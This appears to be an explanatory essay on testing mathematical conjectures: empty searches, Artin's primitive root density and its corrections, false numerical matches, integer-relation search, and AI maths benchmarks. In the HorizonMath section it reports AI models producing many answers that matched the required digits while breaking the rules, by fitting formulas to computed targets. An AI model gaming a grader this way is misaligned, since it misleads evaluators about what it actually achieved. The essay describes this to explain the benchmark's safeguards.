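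Most of the improvement came from training the model that writes proofs. On the textbook set, training only that model raised the first-attempt success rate from 14.1% to 19.1%, while training only the model that proposes counterexamples raised it to 15.2%. So the system may sometimes find a correct counterexample but fail to prove that it is correct.

Li and colleagues also corrected a mistake in one of their own examples. The original theorem was that a sequence meeting certain conditions never has 523 as its 14th term. After one condition was dropped, a counterexample would be a sequence whose 14th term is 523, but an earlier draft asked for one whose 14th term is not 523. The draft labelled a sequence with 0 in that position correct, although it refuted nothing. Lean would not have caught this, because the proof would have been a valid proof of the wrong statement.

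### Why an empty search can mislead

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every x of 2 or more, at least half of the whole numbers up to x have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. C. B. Haselgrove disproved this in 1958, and Minoru Tanaka showed in 1980 that it first fails at x = 906,150,257. The first failures all lie within a stretch of about 340,000 values. A test of a thousand random values below a billion would have about a 70% chance of missing them all.

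The conjecture holds for so many values of x because, among the integers up to x, those with an odd number of prime factors have a systematic lead, typically about 0.68√x. It fails only where many separate fluctuations combine to more than cancel that lead.

The Mertens conjecture, from 1897, concerns a similar count restricted to numbers not divisible by any square larger than 1. Let M(x) be how many such numbers up to x have an even number of prime factors, minus how many have an odd number. The conjecture is that |M(x)| < √x for every x above 1. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985, but their proof did not produce an explicit counterexample. Greg Hurst later computed M(x) for every x up to 10¹⁶ and found no counterexample. *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (Kim and Nguyen, 2025) shows that the smallest is below exp(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a number with about 8.5 ×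 10¹⁸ digits.

The disproof itself used a directed search. The ratio M(x)/√x behaves like a sum of waves, one for each zero of the Riemann zeta function, and is largest where many of them peak together. Odlyzko and te Riele turned the search for such a place into a geometric problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Using faster lattice methods, Kim and Nguyen found their best value, which checking values of x one at a time could never have reached, in about half a day on a single processor core.

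Counting up from 1 is hopeless here because the ratio grows so slowly. Kotnik and van de Lune suggested from experiments that its peaks have a size of about

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\log\log\log x}$$

This formula gives the following values:

| x | Predicted size of the peaks in \|M(x)\|/√x |
|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 0.52 |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.57 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.65 |
| exp(5.15 × 10²³) | 1.00 |

Going from 10⁸ to 10¹⁶ takes a hundred million times as many cases and raises the ratio by only 0.05. The predicted ratio is still far below 1 at 10¹⁶, so an evaluator should expect to find no counterexample there even though the conjecture is false. The formula may well be wrong in detail. It implies an exponent for the first counterexample about 26,000 times larger than the one in Kim and Nguyen's bound, and they think this damages the formula's credibility. But the other surviving proposals they list also use powers of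 log log log x.

A count of passed cases does not show this kind of growth. Recording the smallest margin by which the conjecture holds in each range is more useful, because it shows whether that margin shrinks from one range to the next.

### Reporting an empty search

A report that a search found nothing should therefore include:

- **the range**, such as every connected graph of degree 3 with up to 14 vertices, or every x up to 10¹⁶
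- **the method**, including whether the search was exhaustive, random or directed, whether the arithmetic was exact, and how close any case came to failing
- **the reason to expect a counterexample there** if the conjecture is false

The 621 graphs that passed the pairing-off test had at most 14 vertices, but a counterexample of degree 3 needs at least 16. It must contain at least three clusters with an odd number of vertices, at least five in each, and at least one further vertex to connect them. Each cluster is attached by a single edge. The search could not have found such a graph, so its passes were no evidence about larger graphs.

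A reason can come from a structural argument like that one or from a theory of how fast the relevant quantity grows. Another option is to run the same search on similar claims known to be false and report how many it refutes. If none of these is available, the report should give the range and state that nobody knows whether it is large enough.

Davila gives the first two items in unusual detail for the common-divisor graphs. He checked certain identities with exact fractions for every n from 2 to 1,000, and tested two other statements on 494 stored degree sequences and 14,256 random ones with at most 60 terms. He found no violations, which was expected because he also proves these results, but the tests exposed indexing errors during development.

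For a bound that he can't prove, he plots the largest value reached so far as n increases to 10,000. The conjectured limit is 1.5, and his computed values stay below 1.45. The plot shows how narrow the margin is, but it is still unknown whether the bound holds for larger n.

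## Deriving a number that could prove the conjecture wrong

No search could find a counterexample to some conjectures, such as the claim that 10 is a primitive root for infinitely many primes. A whole number g is a primitive root modulo a prime p if the powers of g leave every remainder from 1 to p − 1 when divided by p. For g = 10 and any prime other than 2 or 5, this means the decimal digits of 1/p repeat only after p − 1 places, the longest possible period. The fraction 1/7 = 0.142857142857… has the full period of 6, so 10 is a primitive root modulo 7, but 1/11 = 0.0909… has a period of only 2.

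As with twin primes, no finite list of cases could contradict this claim, so an evaluator has to replace it with a more precise one that predicts a number. Instead of claiming that a property holds for infinitely many primes, the evaluator can predict the share of primes that have it, just as a claim that a sequence converges can be replaced with a prediction of its limit and how fast it converges.

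### Choosing the number

An anchor's sharpness is the gap between the conjecture's prediction and a rival's, divided by the measurement error. The common kinds of anchor usually rank as follows, sharpest first.

| Anchor | Example | How well it separates rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value in a small case | A formula for the number of connected graphs of degree 3 must give 4,060 at 16 vertices | There is no measurement error, so one wrong value refutes the formula |
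| Limiting constant | The 1.3203 in the twin prime formula | Very well, if finite cases approach the limit quickly |
| Density | The share of primes for which 10 is a primitive root | Well, if the sample is large enough |
| Leading correction | The first term after the main one in a count of primes | It can separate theories that agree in the limit, but a much larger main term hides it |
| Growth exponent | The 1/2 in √x | Poorly, because many unrelated processes share an exponent |

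The order of approximation needed depends on the competing theories. If two theories share the same limit, for instance, only an exact value or a leading correction can distinguish them.

A good anchor also meets four conditions:

- It follows from the conjecture. Otherwise a mismatch may refute only the extra step that produced the number.
- A rival theory predicts a different value.
- Someone can compute the true value without relying on the conjecture or its supporting argument.
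- The model could not have looked the value up, or fitted its formula to it.

The last condition excludes many of the numbers that come with AI-written formulas. Liu notes that systems in which a model proposes candidates and a program scores them work best when the objective is a computable number. A formula from such a system matches its target because the search selected for that match.

Long before AI, in 1808, Adrien-Marie Legendre proposed that the number of primes up to x is about x/(log x − 1.08366), a formula whose constant he fitted to tables of primes. The constant matched his tables well, but Carl Friedrich Gauss's rival estimate, the integral of 1/log t, correctly implies that the best value approaches 1 as x grows. The value that reproduces the actual count is 1.088 at x = 10⁵, 1.076 at 10⁶, 1.057 at 10⁹ and 1.041 at 10¹².

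### Artin's density

In 1927 Emil Artin conjectured that every whole number g other than −1 and the perfect squares is a primitive root for infinitely many primes, and he predicted what share of all primes these make up. The derivation in Moree's survey, *Artin's primitive root conjecture*, starts from the fact that g is not a primitive root modulo p exactly when some prime q divides p − 1 and g^((p−1)/q) leaves remainder 1 on division by p. We call this a failure at q. For example, 10 fails at q = 5 modulo 11, because 10² = 100 leaves remainder 1.

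Suppose that g is not a perfect power, and fix q.

1. Primes spread evenly over the q − 1 nonzero remainders on division by q, so q divides p − 1 for a share 1/(q − 1) of them.
2. For those primes, g^((p−1)/q) is one of the q remainders whose q-th power is 1. If all q are equally likely, it equals 1 with a chance of 1/q.
3. The chance of a failure at q is therefore 1/(q(q − 1)).
4. A primitive root has no failure at any q. If failures at different q are independent, the chances of avoiding them multiply:

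$$A=\prod_{q\ \text{prime}}\left(1-\frac{1}{q(q-1)}\right)=\frac12\cdot\frac56\cdot\frac{19}{20}\cdot\frac{41}{42}\cdots\approx 0.3739558$$

The first four factors multiply to 0.386, and the full product is about 0.374. So 2, 3, 5 and 10 should each be a primitive root for about 37.4% of primes.

Perfect powers need a different factor. If g = 8 = 2³ and 3 divides p − 1, then 8^((p−1)/3) = 2^(p−1), which always leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. The factor for q = 3 drops from 5/6 to 1/2, and the density falls to 0.2244. For a perfect square, the factor for q = 2 is zero, which is correct because a square is never a primitive root modulo an odd prime. The argument therefore gives the exact answer in this extreme case, even though it still contains a mistake.

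### Where the computations disagreed

In 1957 Derrick and Emma Lehmer compared Artin's density with computer counts. *Refinements of Artin's primitive root conjecture* (Goldmakher, Martin and Péringuey, 2025) reports that the counts supported the density for some bases g but not for others. Artin wrote that he had been careless and that the computer had exposed his mistake.

Base 5 shows what had gone wrong. A failure at 2 means that 5 is a square modulo p, or in other words that some square leaves the same remainder as 5. For odd primes other than 5, this happens exactly when p leaves remainder 1 or 4 on division by 5. A failure at 5 requires p to leave remainder 1. So every prime with a failure at 5 also has a failure at 2, and the factor 19/20 removes primes that the factor 1/2 has already removed. Without the extra factor, the density is

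$$\frac{A}{19/20}=\frac{20}{19}A\approx 0.3936$$

Among 10,000 primes, Artin's original value predicts that 5 is a primitive root for about 3,740, and the corrected value predicts about 3,936. If the primes were a random sample, the standard error would be √(10,000 × 0.374 × 0.626), or about 48, so the two predictions are about four standard errors apart. Primes are not a random sample, so this is only a rough guide to how many to test. The 25 primes below 100 would be far too few, because the two formulas predict 9.3 and 9.8, with a standard error of 2.4. The actual count is 12.

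The choice of base matters even more than the number of primes. Let s be g divided by its largest square factor. As Goldmakher and colleagues give the corrected formula, a base that is not a perfect power needs a correction only if s leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. The factor is then

$$F_g=1-\prod_{q\mid s}\frac{-1}{q^2-q-1}$$

From this formula one can work out how many primes it takes to put four standard errors between the corrected density and Artin's 0.37396:

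| Base | Correction factor | Corrected density | Primes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 6/5 | 0.44875 | about 700 |
| 5 | 20/19 | 0.39364 | about 9,700 |
| 13 | 156/155 | 0.37637 | about 640,000 |
| 21 | 204/205 | 0.37213 | about 1.1 million |
| 2, 3 or 10 | 1 | 0.37396 | no number is enough |

Among the bases from 2 to 12, only 5 needs a correction. Someone who tested 2, 3, 6, 7 and 10 to a billion primes each would have found excellent agreement with a formula that is false in general. Averaging over bases would also have hidden the problem, since Artin's original density is, according to Moree, correct on average over a long enough range of bases. So when nobody has a rival theory yet, it is safer to spread the computing over different kinds of cases and report each case separately.

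### Testing the independence assumption itself

Artin's argument assumes without proof that failures at a few different q are independent, and that infinitely many conditions can be combined by multiplying their chances. For any finite set of q, Chebotarev's density theorem already gives the true joint density, so the independence assumption could have been checked algebraically from the start. Moree points out that the difficulty of the problem lies in the infinitely many q, but the mistake exposed by the Lehmers' counts was in the easier assumption, independence.

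Testing a suspect independence assumption often takes less computation than testing the final number. If p's remainder on division by 5 had no bearing on whether 5 is a square modulo p, then 5 would be a non-square for about half of the primes that leave remainder 1. But 5 is a square modulo all ten such primes below 200, from 11 to 191. Under independence, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. These ten primes give nearly as strong evidence against the assumption as thousands of primes give against the predicted density, although someone has to think of the comparison first.

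Testing the conditions in pairs is not always enough to show that they are independent. For base 21, any two of the failures at 2, 3 and 7 are independent, but failures at both 3 and 7 guarantee a failure at 2, because 21 is a square modulo every prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 21. The chance of avoiding all three is therefore 204/504, whereas multiplying the separate chances would give 205/504. The correction lowers the density for base 21 but raises it for base 5.

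Artin worked out a correction in a 1958 letter to the Lehmers but never published it, and other mathematicians later made similar mistakes. Moree reports that Helmut Hasse published a correction factor in 1964 that is wrong for composite bases that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 21. Later, François Rodier needed the density of primes that have 2 as a primitive root and leave remainder 3, 19 or 27 when divided by 28. Twelve remainders are possible, so Rodier took three twelfths of A. Base 2 needs no correction over all primes, but it does within this subset. Assuming a generalized Riemann hypothesis, the correct value is 21A/82, which is 2.4% higher than Rodier's.

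A good repair should therefore account for the dependence instead of adjusting only the value that failed. Moree describes a probabilistic model that does this. For a base g that is not a perfect power, the model counts only the primes modulo which g is a non-square, and treats g as a random choice among the non-squares. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis for the relevant number fields, this gives the right density for every such base, so the only dependence Artin had missed was the one involving squares. *Character sums for primitive root densities* (2011) calls the resulting adjustment the "entanglement correction factor".

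The same derivation gives more numbers to check a conjecture against. Goldmakher and colleagues predict how many different q a base fails at, not just whether it fails at any. For base 2, their formula gives no failures for 37.4% of primes, exactly one for about 49%, and two or more for about 14%. A rival formula that happened to give the right density would probably get the other two shares wrong. These shares are also better tests of a present-day model, because its training data very likely included the value of A but may not have included the share with exactly one failure.

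### Hooley's proof and the hypothesis it needs

In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved the corrected formula, assuming a generalized Riemann hypothesis. His proof deals with the infinitely many q by splitting them according to size. In Moree's sketch for base 2, which counts primes up to x, there are four ranges:

- For q up to (log x)/6, Hooley combines the conditions exactly, as the algebra requires. The hypothesis keeps the errors small, and this range produces the main term.
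- From there to √x/(log x)², he adds up the primes with a failure at each q. The hypothesis shows that the total is negligible.
- From √x/(log x)² to √x log x, he uses only the fact that q divides p − 1. There are few enough such primes because the range is so narrow.
- For larger q, a failure forces p to divide 2^m − 1 for some m below √x/log x, and those numbers have too few prime factors to matter.

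The proof Alpöge announced in November 2026 does not supply the hypothesis Hooley needed. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, it covers the Riemann zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions, which are variants of the zeta function with periodic coefficients. Hooley needed the hypothesis for the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number fields. A number field is the rational numbers extended by roots of polynomials, and each one has its own Dedekind zeta function. For base 5 and q = 3, for example, the field contains the cube roots of 5 and the complex cube roots of 1. The proof does cover the field for q = 2, which adds only √5 to the rationals, because that field's zeta function is a product of two functions the proof covers.

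The two hypotheses are easy to confuse because papers name them differently. *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) calls the statement for Dirichlet L-functions the generalized Riemann hypothesis and the one for all number fields the extended Riemann hypothesis. *The least prime with a given primitive root* (Johnston and Naik, 2026) follows a common usage and calls Hooley's assumption the generalized Riemann hypothesis too. A reader who matched only the names would wrongly conclude that Artin's conjecture was proved on 20 November.

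Nine days later, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extended Alpöge's method to totally real and CM fields. In both kinds of field, a real number has only real conjugates (the other roots of its minimal polynomial). Hooley's field for q = 3 contains the real cube root of 5, whose two conjugates are complex, so the new theorem doesn't cover that field either. As of 1 December, *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) still listed the hypothesis for all number fields as unproved.

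Weaker results hold for every number field. In October, Dean Cureton and Jesse Thorner (2026) used the system AxiomProver to prove that no Dedekind zeta function has a zero with real part above 1 − 1/6000. Their paper is *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, and they later lowered the bound to 31/32. Hooley assumed the same statement with 1/2 as the bound. With 31/32, his argument would control q only up to about x^(1/32), and his method for the narrow range near √x is too weak to cover the rest.

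That doesn't exclude a different proof. Cureton and Thorner took their strategy from recent work on Artin's conjecture, and *A non-abelian large sieve and Artin's primitive root conjecture* (2026) derives that conjecture from an unproved inequality instead of a Riemann hypothesis. Because new results are appearing so quickly, an evaluator should repeat the literature search before describing the conjecture as open or proved.

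A. I. Vinogradov proved, without assuming any unproven hypothesis, that the true share of primes can't exceed the corrected density in the limit. For base 21 this upper bound is 0.37213, below Artin's original value of 0.37396, so the original formula is false there. For base 5 the bound is above Artin's value, so it can't refute the original formula.

### When the conjecture yields no number

Sometimes the missing number is an unspecified constant, as in the first version of the 2021 knot conjecture. An evaluator can ask the model for specific values and how it obtained them. A failed test then rules out those values, but the conjecture may still hold with others.

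If the conjecture is qualitative, a heuristic derivation may turn it into a quantitative one, as Artin's did. The test then covers the conjecture and the added assumptions together. The Lehmers' counts refuted the predicted density for base 5, but they weren't evidence against the claim that 5 is a primitive root for infinitely many primes. If anything, they favoured it, since 5 is a primitive root more often than Artin had predicted.

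When no exact value is available, it can also help to predict which of two quantities is larger, or whether a quantity is positive or negative. Someone who understood only the direction of each correction could predict that −3 and 5 are primitive roots more often than 2, and 21 less often. Each such prediction has an even chance of being right by luck, so several are needed, preferably in cases where a rival conjecture implies the opposite.

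It may also be possible to compute the number in a related setting. Number theorists often replace whole numbers with polynomials whose coefficients come from a finite number system, because they can prove more there. Herbert Bilharz published a proof of Artin's conjecture in such a setting in 1937. In *On Artin's Primitive Root Conjecture for Function Fields over F_q* (2023), Hochfilzer and Waxman explain that this proof is correct only if g meets an extra condition. They proved the remaining cases and found that a correction factor appears there too. Artin could have learned from this setting that his formula needed a correction, but for decades the proof had a gap in exactly the cases that would have shown it.

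If none of these approaches yields a number, the evaluator should record that the conjecture has no anchor. The evaluator shouldn't compute a related quantity instead and count a plausible result as support, because a quantity doesn't test the conjecture if it could have come out differently without contradicting it.

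## Deciding how many matching digits are enough

The numbers π⁴ + π⁵ and e⁶ both round to 403.4288 at seven digits, but at eight digits π⁴ + π⁵ rounds to 403.42878 and e⁶ to 403.42879. This is a false match, in which a formula and a computed number agree to the digits checked but are not equal. Conjectures that give a constant in closed form, as an exact finite expression in standard constants and functions, are especially prone to false matches because there are so many short expressions that some are close to any number. The number of digits needed to rule out coincidence therefore depends on how many formulas someone tried.

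### How many false matches to expect

Suppose a search tries M wrong formulas, whose values spread evenly over an interval of width W, and accepts any value within ε of the target. The accepted values fill a window of width 2ε, so each formula has a chance of 2ε/W of landing in it. The expected number of false matches is

$$\frac{2\varepsilon M}{W}$$

Agreement to six decimals means ε is half a unit in the sixth place, so 2ε is 10⁻⁶. For a million formulas with values over an interval of length 10, the expected number of false matches is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁶ / 10, or 0.1. At 12 decimals, the expected number falls to 10⁻⁷.

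The evaluator has to compare the expected number of false matches with the chance that the search contained a correct formula at all. If that chance is 1% and the search is expected to produce 0.1 false matches at six decimals, a match at that precision is about ten times as likely to be false as true, but a match at 12 decimals is about 100,000 times as likely to be true as false.

The number of formulas per unit of length can be much higher near the target than the average, M/W, because the values of short formulas tend to cluster around small numbers. The tolerance also has to allow for errors in the computed value, since a constant with eight reliable decimals can't confirm a formula to 12. M has to include every formula that anyone tried, including those that a model discarded and left out of its output.

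The number of candidate formulas behind an AI-written conjecture is often unavailable, but an evaluator can estimate it from the formula itself. If the formula contains six freely chosen digits, there are about a million others of the same form, and the search could have returned any of them.

The evaluator can also use decoys, changing the target slightly, say by 0.001, and asking the model for a formula for the altered number with the same instructions and number of digits. An equally short formula for a decoy is almost certainly a false match. By testing a few dozen decoys, the evaluator can estimate roughly how often the search succeeds by luck without knowing M.

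### Integer-relation search

Many closed forms express a number as a combination of known constants with integer coefficients. An integer relation among the numbers x₁, …, xₙ is a set of integers a₁, …, aₙ, not all zero, for which a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ = 0. For example, to test whether a number α is a root of a polynomial of degree 4 with integer coefficients, one looks for an integer relation among 1, α, α², α³ and α⁴.

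The usual algorithm for this is PSLQ. Bailey and Broadhurst's *Parallel Integer Relation Detection* describes how PSLQ keeps a list of n numbers, each a whole-number combination of the original constants, and repeatedly recombines them to make them smaller. The numbers normally stay within two or three orders of magnitude of each other as they shrink, but when one of them is an exact relation, it suddenly drops to the level of the rounding error. A larger drop gives more confidence that the relation is real, and a number 10¹⁰⁰ times smaller than the largest in the list almost certainly marks a true relation.

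To find a relation among n constants with coefficients of up to d digits, PSLQ needs more than about nd digits of each constant. The false-match formula shows why:

1. Each coefficient can take about 10^d values, so there are about 10^(nd) combinations.
2. Their sums spread over an interval of width about 10^d.
3. If each constant has D reliable digits, multiplying it by a d-digit coefficient raises the error to about 10^(d−D). That is the tolerance.
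4. The expected number of false relations is therefore about 10^(d−D) × 10^(nd) / 10^d, or 10^(nd−D).

A search for an integer relation among n numbers, with coefficients of up to d digits, needs each number to at least nd digits. With fewer digits, many false relations appear. Each digit beyond nd makes them ten times rarer. Bailey and Broadhurst report that PSLQ programs reliably find most relations with about 15% more digits than this minimum.

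One example comes from the logistic map, a simple model of chaos that repeatedly replaces x with rx(1 − x). At r = 3.54409035955…, the values change from a repeating cycle of four to a cycle of eight. A predecessor of PSLQ found that this r is a root of a polynomial of degree 12 whose largest coefficient is 4,913. With 13 coefficients of up to four digits, the search needs at least 52 digits of r. With only the 12 digits printed here, the rule predicts roughly 10⁴⁰ false relations, which would make it impossible to pick out the true polynomial.

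A search that finds no formula can also rule out candidates. The Riemann zeta values ζ(2), ζ(3) and ζ(4) can each be written as a fraction times a rapidly converging series. Some mathematicians suggested that ζ(5) might have a similar formula, with a simple fraction or a root of a polynomial as the multiplier. Computations with PSLQ showed that if the multiplier is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients and degree 25 or less, the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients must exceed 2 × 10³⁷. By the nd rule, excluding so many polynomials takes nearly 1,000 digits. If an AI model proposes a formula with a simple multiplier of this kind, the formula is therefore wrong, even if it matches the first 15 digits.

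### Matching two tables

The Ramanujan Machine, which a team at the Technion in Israel developed between about 2019 and 2021, searches for formulas that express constants such as e and π as continued fractions. One that mathematicians have since proved is

$$\frac{e}{e-2}=4-\cfrac{1}{5-\cfrac{2}{6-\cfrac{3}{7-\cdots}}}$$

In one of its methods, the program computes a table of simple expressions in the constant, such as e/(e − 2), and a table of continued fractions whose entries follow simple polynomials. It looks for values that appear in both tables at low precision, then recomputes those matches to more digits and discards the ones that no longer agree.

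Here M is the number of pairs, because any entry in one table could match any entry in the other. Two tables of a million entries give 10¹² pairs. If the values are spread over an interval of length 10, we would expect about ten false matches at ten decimals of agreement and 10⁻³⁹ at 50 decimals.

Mathematicians have proved some of the machine's formulas, with proofs still appearing in 2026, and others remain open. The share that have been proved is a poor guide to the share that are true, because a true formula may remain unproved if it hasn't interested anyone who could prove it.

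### A constant that matched for decades

A self-avoiding walk is a path on a grid that never visits the same point twice. On the square grid, the number of such walks with n steps grows roughly like μⁿ, where μ is about 2.638. No one knows an exact expression for this growth constant. For the hexagonal grid, Bernard Nienhuis conjectured in 1982 that the constant is √(2 + √2), and Hugo Duminil-Copin and Stanislav Smirnov proved it thirty years later.

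In the 1980s Anthony Guttmann looked for a polynomial with whole-number coefficients that had the square-grid constant μ as a root. Working from a six-digit estimate, he found 13t⁴ − 7t² − 581, which has the root 2.63815853034174…. Estimates of μ became far more precise over the following decades and continued to agree with this root. Jacobsen, Scullard and Guttmann (2016), in *On the growth constant for square-lattice self-avoiding walks*, refuted the conjecture that the two are equal, finding that they differ in the 12th digit.

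| Year | Estimate of μ | Quoted error | Distance from the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.638158534 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.9 times the error |
| 2012 | 2.63815853035 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.4 times the error |
| 2016 | 2.63815853032790 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 460 times the error |

The conjecture stood until 2016 because the root differs from the best estimate of μ by only 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, which is less than the error in every earlier estimate. It is harder to say why a wrong polynomial came so close.

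The original six-digit match was not evidence. Even among the polynomials at⁴ + bt² + c with integer coefficients, where a runs from 1 to 13 and b from −13 to 13, we would expect about two to have a root that agrees with μ to six digits by chance.

The later digits should have been much better evidence, since Guttmann hadn't used them to find the polynomial. If the root of a wrong polynomial is equally likely to be anywhere in the original six-digit range, it has only about a 1 in 250,000 chance of falling within the error of the 2012 estimate. Jacobsen and colleagues don't explain the coincidence. It may be luck, since mathematicians have compared many constants with many formulas, and the coincidences that last are the ones that become known. But an evaluator who relied on the digits in 2012 would have had good reason to believe a false conjecture.

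The polynomial's imaginary roots were a warning sign unrelated to the matching digits. The polynomial has two real roots, near 2.638 and −2.638, and two imaginary ones. The real roots correspond to singularities, points where a function stops behaving smoothly, of the walks' generating function, a power series whose coefficients are the numbers of walks. The imaginary roots suggested two more singularities, but numerical studies of the series had found no sign of them. *Self-avoiding walks crossing a square*, a paper from before the refutation, was suitably careful to describe μ as numerically indistinguishable from the root without claiming that they were equal.

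### A series that is right for 268 decimals

Luck is not the only source of false matches. Borwein and Borwein (1992), in *Strange Series and High Precision Fraud*, present twelve striking formulas, of which five are exact and seven are false. The false ones are correct to between 30 digits and more than 42 billion. One of them is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{\lfloor n\tanh\pi\rfloor}{10^n}\approx\frac{1}{81}$$

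The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, and tanh π is about 0.99627. The two sides agree to 268 decimal places. The Borweins count 267 digits because they leave out the first decimal of 1/81, which is a zero.

Cook (2021) explains in *Close but no cigar* where the agreement ends. Since tanh π is slightly less than 1, n tanh π is slightly less than n and rounds down to n − 1 as long as n is below 1/(1 − tanh π), which is about 268.2. If this held for every n, the sum would be exactly 1/81. But 269 tanh π is just below 268, so it rounds down to 267 instead of 268, and the sum falls short of 1/81 from the 269th decimal on.

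The false-match formula gives such agreement a probability of roughly 10⁻²⁶⁸, but it assumes that the digits agree or disagree at random. Here all 268 decimals match because tanh π is within 0.4% of 1, and checking a hundred more of them would have tested the same fact again. Checking one distant term is far more effective. For n = 1,000, n tanh π rounds down to 996 instead of 999. No term can exceed n − 1, so this one smaller value proves that the sum is less than 1/81.

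The formula that holds to 42 billion digits also has a simple cause:

$$\left(\frac{1}{10^5}\sum_{n=-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-n^2/10^{10}}\right)^2\approx\pi$$

The sum adds the heights of a very wide bell curve at every whole number. The area under the curve is exactly 10⁵√π, and for a curve this wide and smooth, the sum differs from it by only about one part in 10^(4.3 × 10¹⁰). *Dubious Identities* (Bradshaw and Vignat, 2023) adds five new entries to the Borweins' collection, some of which are false in the same way.

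### Fitting the digits on purpose

A model that has to match a number may construct a formula to fit it. HorizonMath, a set of research problems that first appeared in March 2026, has to guard against this because it grades closed forms automatically (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*). It also includes problems that ask for a construction better than the published record, or for an object that nobody has found. The current version has 113 problems, ten of which have known solutions and are used for calibration.

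A closed form passes the numerical check if it agrees with a reference value to 20 digits, or to as many as are reliable if there are fewer. Wang and colleagues treat a formula that passes as a strong conjecture rather than a proven result. Twenty digits is ample protection against luck in a search of a million formulas, but not against deliberate fitting. By the nd rule, some combination of five constants with four-digit coefficients will match almost any number to about 20 digits. The benchmark therefore has further safeguards:

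- The prompt shows at most five significant figures of the target.
- The collection leaves out problems that PSLQ or another standard algorithm can solve.
- A language model reads each answer and rejects hard-coded digits, numerical integration, truncated series, circular definitions and coefficients that look fitted.

The instructions for that last check give √30261/26 as an example of a suspicious number. It comes from the refuted conjecture about self-avoiding walks, where solving 13t⁴ − 7t² − 581 = 0 for t² gives (7 + √30261)/26.

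Hiding the later digits has limited effect on a model that can run code, because the problem defines the constant and the model can compute those digits itself. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, produced 50 answers that passed the numerical check but broke the rules, and only ten that the benchmark accepted. GPT-5.4 Pro produced 43 answers that broke the rules and eight that were accepted. For both models, more than 80% of the answers with the right digits broke the rules. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model that checks the rules can also make mistakes.

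The benchmark originally had 101 problems. The project's page, *HorizonMath*, gives GPT-5.4 Pro a score of 7% on them, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3% each. In the revised paper, GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting leads, with 13 of 113 problems solved (11.5%). Seven of those 13 are calibration problems, and the solutions to the other six are new results that experts have checked. The paper doesn't cover the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, so the score is weak evidence of how the best systems of late 2026 would perform.

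One of the new results concerns an integral that arises in a calculation with spinors, objects that physicists use to describe particles such as electrons. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

$$I_0=\frac{\Gamma(1/4)^2}{8\sqrt{\pi}}+\frac{\Gamma(3/4)^2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\approx 1.7742504$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula has only a few small numbers in it, and it agrees with the integral to 140 digits. Wang and colleagues also give a derivation, so the result no longer depends on the digits.

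Far fewer digits can be enough when the derivation comes first. On a calibration problem about the Airy function, DeepSeek V4 Pro derived the answer ln 3/(24π²) and then compared it with the given value of 0.0046380. If wrong answers were spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, a wrong answer would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching. On a problem about the volume of a knot, the same model tried one combination of special functions after another against the target, so a five-digit match would have been much weaker evidence.

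### Programs that check constructions

Some problems ask for an object or an algorithm, so there are no digits to compare. FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection from the research group Epoch AI, gives each problem its own checking program, called a verifier. For some problems, passing the verifier proves the answer correct. For example, a Hadamard matrix of order 668 is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions, and a program can check every pair. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, an Anthropic researcher reported such a matrix on 12 August 2026, crediting three people and Claude.

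Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* launch announcement explains that the verifier runs the proposed algorithm on challenge cases that have no known construction and are too large to solve by trial and error. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the result of such a check "strong numerical evidence", short of a full proof. Its example is factoring large numbers within a time limit that mathematicians believe can't be met without a breakthrough. A program that succeeded would show that something important had happened, but it wouldn't prove a general theorem.

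Epoch AI counts a solution in its headline results only after a mathematician has confirmed it. One problem asked for an exact description of the absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers, which encodes the symmetries of polynomial equations over that number system. AI models gave answers that passed the verifier, and Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of ℚ₂* described them as likely correct but not yet proved. *FrontierMath Gets a Full Proof, AMD Opens the Training Pipeline* (highlearningrate, 2026) reports that Epoch AI marked the problem as solved in July, after David Roe and David Turturean wrote a full proof.

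Verifiers can also miss correct answers. On 31 July 2026, when Epoch AI expanded the collection to 50 problems, it removed two whose verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". One was to find a surface with many singular points, which are points where the surface isn't smooth. The other was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number 1, meaning that one pass of the string through itself can untie it. Epoch AI tests its verifiers on similar problems with known solutions, but an unsolved problem may have a solution in a form nobody anticipated.

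A lack of solutions is also weak evidence because a problem may have no solution that a verifier could accept. Epoch AI estimates that this is true of 10% to 40% of its problems, either because the object doesn't exist or because it is too large to check. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, points out that such checks are one-sided, and his benchmark instead accepts a formal proof of either a conjecture or its negation.

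### Matching the digits to the search

If a formula and a number agree to D decimals, 2ε is 10⁻ᴰ, and the expected number of false matches is 10⁻ᴰM/W. To keep it below 10⁻ᵏ, an evaluator needs

$$D\ge\log_{10}\frac{M}{W}+k$$

For an interval of length 10 and at most one expected false match in a million such searches (k = 6), this gives:

| Search | Formulas | Decimals needed |
|---|---|---|
| One formula, derived before the comparison | 1 | 5 |
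| A million formulas | 10⁶ | 11 |
| Every pair from two tables of a million entries | 10¹² | 17 |
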